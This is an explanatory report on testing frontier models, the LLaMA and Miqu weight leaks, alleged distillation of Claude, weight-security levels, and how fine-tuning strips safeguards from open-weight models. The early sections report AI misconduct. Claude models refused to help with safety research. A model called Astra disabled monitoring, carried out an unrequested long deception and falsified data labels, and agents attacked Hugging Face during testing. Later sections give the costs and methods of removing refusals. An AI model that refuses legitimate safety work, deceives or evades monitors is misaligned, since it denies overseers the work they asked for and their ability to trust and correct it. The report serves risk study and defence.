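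Testers also don't always find the misbehaviour they look for. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues placed four frontier models in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to help with the research. UK AISI found no sabotage by Astra in this setting either.

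A more general reply is that a widely used model will eventually be used in almost every unusual setting. People write vague instructions, set impossible tasks and misconfigure their computers every day. In OpenAI's replay of 54,218 coding tasks from ordinary work, Astra received 34 flags (0.063%) for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. At that rate, a million tasks would produce roughly 630 flags.

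This kind of multiplication works only when the test resembles real use. The replayed tasks came from OpenAI's own engineers, who may give their agents more access than most customers do. A flag from an automated monitor also doesn't confirm that the model misbehaved. Nobody knows how often real users create conditions like those in the supply-chain test, so its result can't be used to estimate how many attacks to expect. It does show that the model will sometimes carry out a long deception that nobody requested, and a developer can act on that without knowing the exact rate.

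### What makes a behaviour test informative

Much depends on how closely the test resembles real work, which is why OpenAI's replay method is promising. OpenAI takes the conversation from a past task up to a certain point and has the new model continue from there, while another model imitates the tools. To check the realism, OpenAI shows a judge model the original continuation and the simulated one and asks which is real. The judge chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect imitation.

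Making a test of dangerous behaviour more realistic can also make it more harmful. The July runs used the real internet, which made them realistic but also allowed malicious files to reach strangers. The later simulation prevented such harm, but Astra often considered whether it was in a simulation and sometimes spotted actual errors in it. Help Net Security reports that the institute regards this as the main limitation of its results. The institute now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an action during a test.

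Testers learn more if they change one feature of the setting at a time. Comparing vague and explicit instructions shows a developer which precaution works. Apollo made a similar comparison with its falsified data. When Apollo explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. A comparison can help even if the model suspects a test, as long as it is equally suspicious in both versions. Testers also need the model's full reasoning and enough time to read it, and they should keep some tests out of the developer's training.

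Tests before release can't cover every setting, so developers also have to watch what the model does afterwards. OpenAI now monitors all external use in which Astra operates tools, with a system like the one it uses internally. If serious flags are much more common than the company predicted from the replayed tasks, it will know that its test was misleading. Under constant monitoring, a model has no unobserved period in which to behave differently, though it may still learn which actions the monitor notices.

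Developers can also learn from old transcripts. After its four incidents, Anthropic searched its transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that matched. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is reassuring about failures that resemble the known ones, but a Claude model may share the blind spots of the Claude models it reviews.

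The supply-chain test has the same limitation, because the institute could design it only after agents had tried such an attack on real people. According to the institute, how to detect failures that no earlier model has shown is an "urgent and open technical question".

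## How weights leave a developer's control, from the LLaMA leak to theft

Theft is only one way a developer can lose control of a model's weights. The first well-known loss happened in early 2023, months before any government set up a body to test frontier models.

### How Meta shared LLaMA

On 24 February 2023, Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced a family of language models called LLaMA. *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presented them as a way for researchers without large computing budgets to study language models and work on problems such as bias and false statements. The models came in four sizes, with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights.

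The LLaMA models were close to the frontier of the time. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on most tests and could run on a single graphics processor, and that the largest version was competitive with the best models from Google and DeepMind. Training the largest version took about 21 days on 2,048 specialised processors, or roughly a million processor-hours. Anyone who obtained the files could use the model without repeating that training.

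People had to apply to Meta for the weights, and Meta decided case by case, although its announcement used the words "publicly releasing". It invited applications from academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories around the world. The licence allowed research but prohibited commercial use. Successful applicants got the files themselves, so Meta then depended on them to follow the licence and keep the files private.

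### The torrent

On Friday 3 March, one week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. The link led to a torrent, a download in which everyone who fetches a file also shares pieces of it with others, so a company has no central server to shut down. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that the link spread quickly. Someone submitted a request on Meta's GitHub page to add the torrent to the official instructions.

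Meta released LLaMA's weights only to approved researchers, though it published later models for anyone to use. Other people then made the LLaMA weights public. The press identified the uploader only as a 4chan user. There is no sign that hackers took the files from Meta's servers, and they presumably came from an approved recipient or from someone who had got them from one.

Meta did not deny the leak. It said some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its way of sharing models. It also tried to have copies removed. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes a notice in which GitHub told a user who had posted the model that Meta considered the posting a copyright infringement or an unauthorised use. That user's page went offline, but the notice did not affect copies already on other people's computers.

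No government had tested LLaMA, although the leak is sometimes used as an argument about government testing. The controls that failed were a licence and a list of recipients. LLaMA had few other safeguards to lose, because it was a model that continued text and Meta had not trained it to refuse dangerous requests the way OpenAI had trained ChatGPT.

The licence still restrained people who had something to lose, such as companies that risked a lawsuit if they built a product on the leaked weights. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution think tank told CyberScoop that this was the worst possible result, because the model was still fairly closed to the general public but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out".

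### From a data centre to a laptop

A week after the torrent appeared, the leaked files became much easier to use. On 10 March, Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Bulgaria, released llama.cpp, a free program for running LLaMA on an Apple laptop. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) described running the 7-billion-parameter version on his laptop that night and the 13-billion-parameter version the next morning. Models in GPT-3's class had usually needed several processors costing more than $8,000 each.

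Gerganov's program relies on quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. LLaMA's weights took up 16 bits each, enough to represent 65,536 different values. The program reduces this to 4 bits, enough for only 16. It divides the weights into small groups, stores one scaling factor for each group, and replaces every weight with a whole number in a small range, such as −8 to 7. If the scaling factor is 0.1, a weight of 0.34 becomes 3, which the program later reads as 0.3. This rounding makes the model somewhat less accurate, but the model usually remains useful.

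For the largest LLaMA model, with 65.2 billion weights, the arithmetic is:

- At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight: 65.2 billion × 2 bytes = about 130 GB
- At 4 bits (half a byte) per weight: 65.2 billion × 0.5 bytes = about 33 GB

The real quantized file is a little bigger, at 38.5 GB according to the program's instructions in the copy that the software project Debian distributes. It also has to store the scaling factors, so each weight takes up about five bits in practice. Even so, the model shrinks to about a third of its original size and fits in the memory of an expensive personal computer.

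The smallest model shrank to about 4 GB. On 12 March, one programmer got it running on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer the size of a bank card. The next day, ten days after the torrent appeared, another ran it on a phone. Both were too slow for regular use. At the speeds Willison quotes, a 100-token answer would have taken about 17 minutes on the Raspberry Pi and 43 minutes on the phone.

### A chatbot for less than $600

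LLaMA continued text and was poor at following instructions. On 13 March, Stanford University researchers reported in *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) that they had cheaply fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model into an assistant, also called Alpaca, that followed instructions better.

They began with 175 examples of instructions and answers written by people. They gave some of these to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, and had it write more in the same style. This produced 52,000 examples for less than $500. They then trained LLaMA on the examples for three hours on eight processors, which cost less than $100.

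Turning the smallest model into an assistant took 24 processor-hours. The computing needed to train a model grows roughly with the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, so Meta probably used about 75,000 processor-hours to train the original version, about 3,000 times as much.

Five of the Stanford researchers compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The test was small and covered everyday tasks such as writing emails, and the judges had built Alpaca themselves, so it doesn't show that the two models were equally capable. Alpaca often made things up, and it named the wrong city as the capital of Tanzania. But the fine-tuning had achieved its purpose of making the model behave like a commercial assistant.

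The Stanford team followed Meta's licence when it built Alpaca, although people often wrongly describe the model as a product of the leak. The team limited Alpaca to academic research and asked Meta before releasing any weights. But it published its examples and recipe, and anyone with the leaked files could follow the recipe.

The team also put a demonstration of Alpaca online, with a content filter and a hidden statistical mark in its output. They acknowledged that people could avoid both by training their own version. They later took the demonstration down because of hosting costs and the filter's weaknesses. They could do so because it ran on their servers, but they could not have withdrawn a version that someone else had trained at home.

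### What harm followed

In a letter on 6 June 2023 (U.S. Senate, 2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who later proposed compulsory testing, asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, how the company had assessed the risk of a leak. They also asked how many researchers had received the weights, how Meta had vetted those researchers, and whether it had considered offering access through an API instead. They put "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread.

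The letter warned of fraud, malware, harassment and other crimes. It cited only one actual use of LLaMA that resembled misuse, in which people used the model to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. The senators also reported that LLaMA would write a letter from someone pretending to be a relative in trouble and asking for money, while ChatGPT refused. This was a real difference in safeguards, but the senators didn't identify a victim of such a letter. The more serious abuses they described involved other models, including ChatGPT, a closed model.

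Three months was a short time to find harm, and private use of a downloaded model, such as writing scam emails, leaves no record with the developer. Still, the model's abilities were modest, and much of what it could write was available from other sources. The leak is therefore good evidence that weights spread quickly and can't be recalled, but poor evidence about how much damage they do. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried at the time that nobody knew what such models could do. He wrote that the more of them were in circulation, the greater the chance that someone would discover "a genuinely dangerous feature".

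Critics told VentureBeat, a technology news site, that the senators' letter threatened open-source AI. Fortune (2023) had reported in March that Meta said it would continue its open research, and VentureBeat described the company as increasing its commitment to openness even while lawmakers were asking questions. Meta still published Llama 2 for general download in July, under a licence that allowed most commercial uses.

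Meta tried and failed to limit who could hold the weights of the first LLaMA, but it decided that Llama 2 didn't need such limits and published the weights itself. A government that wanted to prevent leaks would look at security and the vetting of recipients, but those measures don't affect a company that wants to publish its weights.

### The different routes

| Route | What the outsider gets | What the developer can still do |
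|---|---|---|
| Deliberate publication | An exact copy, available to anyone | Publish a safer version and hope that people switch to it |
| Leak by a recipient | An exact or compressed copy, often public | Send takedown notices and take the leaker to court |
| Theft by outsiders or insiders | An exact copy, probably kept secret | Repair its security, if it notices |
| Distillation | Answers from which to train a different model | Close the accounts that collect them |
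| Unauthorised access | Use of the model, without the weights | End the access and examine the records |

People who have been given a model's weights can leak them without hacking. In late January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. According to VentureBeat, people soon noticed that the model scored close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark. They suspected it came from Mistral, a French AI company.

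Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer that had early access. Mistral had made the model by further training Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published. The leaked version was quantized and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that helps to establish where a file came from. A watermark may discourage further leaks, but it doesn't stop the file from working. Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster consider crediting Mistral, and didn't demand that Hugging Face remove the model.

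Mistral could joke because the model was already old and the company published many of its models anyway. The case would have been much more serious if the customer had been testing a model with dangerous abilities.

Both leaks show the risk of giving files to many people, even if each of them is reliable. If each recipient independently has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 1% with ten recipients and about 63% with 1,000. Vetting lowers the risk from each recipient, but a developer that shares weights widely needs very good vetting to keep the overall risk low. The same applies to sharing weights with testers, hosting companies and government facilities.

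### Access that a developer can end

In April 2026, unauthorised users gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected partners. They could use the model but did not have its weights. A developer can end such access, although it can't take back any help the intruders have already received.

When a newspaper reports that a model has "leaked", it may mean that someone stole a password, which the developer can cancel in minutes, or that someone obtained a copy of the weights, which the developer can't recall. People who downloaded LLaMA in March 2023 can still run it today.

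### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. The Stanford researchers did this when they trained Alpaca on answers from text-davinci-003. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation is contentious when a competitor does it against the terms of service.

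On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, generated with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges alleged | What Anthropic says it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass censorship |
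| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and coordination of tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It says the companies went through resellers that spread the requests over large networks of accounts, so that when Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed these requests with those of ordinary customers. In one technique, DeepSeek had Claude write out, step by step, the reasoning that could have led to a finished answer. A model trained on such text can learn how to approach a problem as well as what to answer.

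Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. The MiniMax campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

These details make the allegation plausible, but Anthropic hasn't published the underlying records, and it competes with the companies it accused. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. According to Just Security, OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a House of Representatives committee. That gives the allegation some support, though OpenAI has the same commercial interest. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins, since model developers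 train on one another's output in many ways.

Anthropic also claims that these laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. The number of exchanges is not enough evidence for that claim. The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek would be a tiny amount of text compared with the trillions of tokens in a modern training run. But they would be almost three times the number of examples that turned LLaMA into Alpaca, which shows that a small collection can have a large effect on a model that is already capable. How much the exchanges helped would depend on what DeepSeek did with the answers.

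The results of a government's capability test of Claude would still apply to a leaked copy, because it would have the same weights, at least until someone changed it. A model distilled from Claude has different weights and may be better or worse at any given task, so testers would have to test it separately. Anthropic warns that a distilled model probably won't keep the original's safeguards. That is likely, because a developer that collects only useful answers has no refusals to train on, though it could add its own.

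Distillation is also easier to interrupt than theft of the weights. A thief needs to copy the weights only once, while distillation takes thousands or millions of requests, all of which pass through the developer's service. Anthropic says it has built classifiers to recognise the pattern and has tightened its checks on the kinds of accounts that the resellers exploited.

### RAND's five security levels

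Theft worries security specialists most, because the thief gets everything and may be a foreign state. RAND, an American research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights* in 2024 to give companies and governments a common way to discuss the problem. The chief executive of Irregular, the security company that has also worked with the British institute, co-wrote it with others. Irregular's summary of the report, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, counts 38 distinct attack methods. An attacker might exploit a flaw in a server, steal an engineer's password, bribe an employee or tamper with equipment before it reaches the data centre.

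The report defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer's defences could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers that the defences could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort, often against whichever target is easiest |
| SL3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable state agencies in their ordinary operations |
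| SL5 | The same agencies when the theft is one of their top priorities |

The levels are defined by who might attack, so a developer can't determine its level by counting its security measures. A company could encrypt its weights and screen its staff but still be at SL2 if a criminal group could get in through a supplier. SL4 and SL5 differ mostly in the attacker's effort. A state agency that makes one company's weights a top priority can spend years on the task and recruit insiders.

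The size of the files helps defenders somewhat. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2,000 GB, which a thief could copy in about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the developer limited all outgoing traffic from the computers that hold the weights to a hundredth of that speed, the same theft would take about 18 days, giving the security staff time to notice. But the thief could first quantize the weights to four bits each, which would cut the time to less than five days. An employee who could carry out a storage drive would avoid the network limit entirely.

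Outsiders can only estimate which level companies have reached, since none of them publishes a full account of its weaknesses. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI on data centres and model weights, the speaker gave a personal estimate that most frontier laboratories were completing SL2 and moving to SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of SL4. The speaker added that nobody states this publicly. If the estimate is about right, most laboratories could stop a lone hacker but not a determined intelligence agency.

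SL5 is still some way off. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, by multipliercg, reports that a group called the SL5 Task Force is building prototypes and trying to turn SL5 into a standard that companies could adopt. It also reports that the laboratories' security teams want stronger protection but are trying not to slow development. These aims conflict because researchers need to work with a model's weights to improve it, and every restriction on the weights slows that work. Most of the leading Chinese models multipliercg knows of are open-weight, so nobody needs to steal their weights.

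### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

As of early December 2026, no theft of a frontier model's weights appears to have been publicly confirmed. LLaMA and Miqu leaked through people who had, or probably had, permission to hold the weights. Anthropic's complaint about the Chinese companies concerns Claude's answers, not its weights. The year's best-known intrusion at an AI company, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, exposed some private data, but the agents were looking for information about a test rather than model weights.

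This is only moderately reassuring. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so a developer might not know about a theft, and one that did know might not want to disclose it. A state that had obtained a rival's best model would also want to keep that secret. California's law wouldn't necessarily reveal such a theft either, since it requires a developer to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm.

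Unlike LLaMA, the largest frontier models need racks of specialised processors, so a hobbyist couldn't do much with a stolen copy, even after quantization, but a government or a large company could. This makes secret use by a state more likely than a public leak like LLaMA's in March 2023, at least at first. But a thief who wanted to cause trouble could still post the files for anyone with enough hardware to use.

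AI systems may also make weights easier to steal. After the Hugging Face attack, Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, said that his company's agents already achieved similar results without the latest models (Satter, 2026, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*). If he is right, a small criminal group might soon mount attacks that used to require a large team. RAND's levels describe attackers partly by their skill and resources, so a developer could drop from SL3 to SL2 if attackers get better tools and its defences stay the same.

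## Whether safeguards survive once the weights are public

When a developer publishes a model's weights or a thief posts them, only some of the protections that testers examined remain. The missing ones are easy to list, but it's harder to say how long the rest will last against someone who wants to remove them.

### Filters, account checks and monitoring

Input and output filters are separate from a model's weights. A developer can publish them alongside the model, and a hospital that runs the model for its staff would have good reason to install them. But users can run the model without them, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such tools trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model. The developer also can't check accounts or monitor use when people run the model themselves.

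A user can lose these protections by using a different host, without downloading anything. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI on two services. Moonshot's own service ran a filter, but the other served the official weights without one.

Developers can still look for indirect signs of misuse after they release a model's weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) suggests studying abuse of similar closed services and checking altered copies of the model that people share on public sites. It acknowledges that these methods don't make up for the developer's lost view of how people use the model. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.ai, which develops the open-weight GLM models.

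### Refusals that more training removes

Released weights include the model's trained refusals, but researchers showed in 2023 that further training could remove them cheaply. One team removed the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, the largest of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, for less than $200 in computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Another team used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to compromise the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, with ten examples and for less than $0.20.

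*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites the second result to argue that restricting open weights misses the real weakness, since most commercial developers also sell fine-tuning. The warning about those services is fair, but a developer that runs the training can still refuse the job or delete the resulting model.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five that other researchers had specially hardened. They scored the harmfulness of each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answers were. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general exam, because a model that complies with every request but has lost its abilities is little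 help to a criminal. For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74.

In a smaller set of tests, larger models were no safer. After the same kind of attack, the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights scored 0.83 and the version with 70 billion scored 0.93.

An independent evaluation in April 2026 examined Kimi K2.5, then a leading open-weight model near the frontier. *Kimi K2.5*, an automated digest of that study, reports that one tester cut the model's refusals from 100% to 5% in about ten hours, using less than $500 of computing, while the model kept its core abilities. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* gives the same cost. Both accounts are second-hand, but the result agrees with what OpenAI found when it removed refusals from its own open-weight model in 2025.

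The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. The largest models also need a lot of hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect this kind of misuse to be limited mostly to well-resourced groups. But only one group has to remove the safeguards, because it can share the altered copy. Casper and colleagues write that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Someone who downloads one of these needs no more skill than any other user.

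Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to answer harmful requests. A law firm that trains a model on its own contracts may therefore weaken the model's safeguards, and it won't know unless it tests the model again.

### Why removal costs so little

Safety training usually leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place, so fine-tuning only has to change how the model responds to a request. That takes far less training than teaching it biology or programming from the beginning.

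The 2025 study *Deep Ignorance* has figures that show the difference in scale. Its models had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. When the researchers later attacked the models by fine-tuning them, each step, or update of the weights, used 16 passages of 2,048 tokens. Earlier work had found that several hundred steps or fewer were enough to undo existing safeguards. With 500 steps as a round figure, the calculation is:

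- Tokens per step: 16 × 2,048 = 32,768
- Tokens in 500 steps: 500 × 32,768 = about 16.4 million
- Share of the original training: 16.4 million ÷ 550 billion = about 0.003%

Each token takes roughly the same amount of computing in both kinds of training, so the attacker would use about 1/34,000 of the original amount.

This suggests two ways to make a safeguard last. A developer can try to make the weights hard to retrain, or can keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model so that an attacker has to teach the model that knowledge.

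### Training a model to resist tampering

The best-known attempt to make weights resist retraining is TAR, a method from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It rehearses the attack during training. The developer fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model towards harm and measures how well the attack worked. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well next time, and repeats this with many simulated attacks. In simplified form, the method looks for weights *θ* that minimise

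average over attacks *a* of *H*(*a*(*θ*)) + *λK*(*θ*)

*a*(*θ*) is the weights after an attack, and *H* is high if the attacked model has regained the dangerous ability. *K* measures the loss of ordinary abilities, and *λ* sets how much the developer values keeping them. Without the second term, the easiest solution would be to ruin the model.

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to knowledge about weapons and to refusals, and reported that it was the first method to withstand their set of attacks. In later tests, two other teams found that TAR had trouble withstanding fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. Hossain and colleagues tested a Llama 3 model that Tamirisa's team had hardened and published. Its worst harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the ordinary version's, but before any attack it scored about 18% on the general exam, compared with about 45% for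 the ordinary version. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, including TAR, to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Some helped against a much weaker attack that used few training steps and mostly harmless data. In the best case, a defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might prevent some accidental damage, but a determined attacker would train for longer.

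Developers of defences often report that a model resists training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers attack the same kinds of defences, the best ones last only several hundred training steps. One likely reason is that each defence is built against a narrow class of attacks, and an attacker can use a different kind. A developer that relies on tamper resistance therefore needs someone other than the defence's inventors to test it.

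### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent a model from learning dangerous biology. They were mainly from EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, and Britain's AI Security Institute. They trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on filtered data, and compared them.

Their filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen". Documents with fewer than two such terms, over 90% of the total, stayed in the training data without further checks. A small language model then classified each remaining document by whether it contained the kind of biology they wanted to exclude. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the main model. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or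 more listed terms, about 8% of the main training data.

The researchers measured what the models had learned with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. They found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. So they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version of the test in which the model couldn't compare the options.

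The filtered models did about as well as random guessing on the harder version, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the excluded kind of text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training had withstood. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't bring the knowledge back, although it quickly disabled circuit breaking, an alternative method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects.

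These 300 million tokens are only 0.06% of the number used in the original training. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training material may be a bigger obstacle than paying for computing. The question set and texts they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. That might stop a lone amateur, but a state laboratory could have its own scientists write the material.

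A model can also use information it doesn't remember if someone supplies it in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant summary with each question. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

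O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right paper could read it without the model's help. This is true of a simple fact, but a model may help more when the answer requires combining several papers or adapting a procedure. Human experts are also better than novices at finding technical information. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether this holds for large models, but if it does, a model that lacks the relevant knowledge would still be slower to find information with a search engine.

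### What filtering costs, and what might replace it

Filters also remove harmless text that could have taught the model something useful. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the targeted material, but only 44% of what it removed was in the target category. One reason is that a single dangerous passage can cause a filter to discard a long and otherwise harmless document, so *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes filtering individual tokens.

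Other researchers train the model on everything but try to confine dangerous knowledge to a part they can later remove. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developer could then keep a full version for trusted users and release a reduced one. With filtering, the developer would have to train a separate model for each group. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a method meant to avoid this. If the separation works, a company could publish the reduced model's weights and still keep the full model for biologists or security specialists who need it.

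The newest approach combines filtering with active suppression. In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models on filtered data but regularly interrupted the training to adjust the weights to make medical text harder to predict. To bring a model with one billion weights up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. However, the model was small, and outside teams have yet to report trying to break the method.

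### Frontier models and hacking skills

As of early December 2026, no published test appears to show that any of these protections holds in a frontier model. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and deliberately undertrained, and the researchers had not turned them into assistants. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, according to the technology news site Forkast. That is about 100 times the size of a model with 6.9 billion weights stored at two bytes each.

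Encouragingly, a 2026 study by Rathi and Radford, which the protein study cites, found that filtering reduced ability in the targeted subject more in larger models. But the largest model it tested had only 1.8 billion weights.

The evidence from a much larger model is less encouraging. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025 with about 120 billion weights, it filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several sets of biology data. It then compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but had trained on the full biology sets. After OpenAI removed both models' refusals, the two models did about equally well in biology, so the halving had no substantial effect. This doesn't refute *Deep Ignorance*, because a model may learn a fact from half of the documents that mention it, but it shows that developers need to test whether their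 filtering worked.

Hacking is harder to filter out than biology. Someone who repairs a flaw in a program needs to understand how an attacker could exploit it, and the defender and the attacker both need to read code, use a command line and find errors. A filter that removed all of this would also remove much of what makes a model useful to programmers. Casper and colleagues list hacking among the skills for which the value of filtering is still an open question.

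When gpt-oss failed at hacking tasks in OpenAI's tests, the cause was usually poor time management, trouble with tools or giving up too soon, and rarely a lack of specialist knowledge. A developer that improves those general skills to build a better programming assistant will probably also make the model better at hacking, even if the training data contains no hacking manuals.

Some open-weight models also do little to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks. Forkast reported on an evaluation in which Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from developing exploits or attempting attacks, so anyone with the published weights could get that help without first removing refusals. In "The Last Ones", the British institute's simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while American frontier models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

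### Testing the altered model before release

People can change a model once its weights are public, so testers need to try such changes before release. In a worst-case fine-tuning test, the tester acts as a capable attacker, removes the model's refusals, trains it on dangerous skills, gives it suitable tools and then measures its abilities. Tse and colleagues call these tests necessary before releasing weights and recommend repeating them whenever the training data, tools or form of release changes materially.

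Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running such tests before release. OpenAI describes the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025).

The researchers imagined an attacker with skilled staff, a good training system, specialist data and at least $1 million for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system. In one round, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.

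They then trained one version for biology, with specialist material and a web browser, and another for hacking, with 264 capture-the-flag challenges and a command line. They compared the results with three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, using a version of o3 without refusals for biology. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", its threshold for models that could help novices create known biological threats.

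In one biology test, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero on long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. It refused to answer, so the test did not measure what it knew. The altered version scored above the experts' baseline of 20%.

| Area | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's four tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Generally the best, often by a small margin |
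| Biology, tests with the non-profit SecureBio | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
| Hacking | Equal or worse on every test | Not compared |

The model fine-tuned for hacking did little better than the original. The original had never refused OpenAI's hacking tests, so removing its refusals did not help, and the fine-tuned model did not use its browser in 74% of attempts. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated networks without hints.

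According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that even the altered model did not reach "High" in biology, chemistry or hacking. OpenAI then published the weights. Wallace and colleagues also judged that the release added little to what existing open-weight models could already do. They had not fine-tuned the existing models for harm, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overstated what gpt-oss added.

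This is a much better test than counting how often a model refuses, and OpenAI reported enough of the design for others to judge it. But OpenAI tested its own product and decided what the results meant, and SecureBio was involved in only part of the work. A government could repeat the exercise if the developer supplied the weights or allowed fine-tuning. One such test could cost at least a tenth of the American centre's $10 million a year at the budget OpenAI assumed for its attacker.

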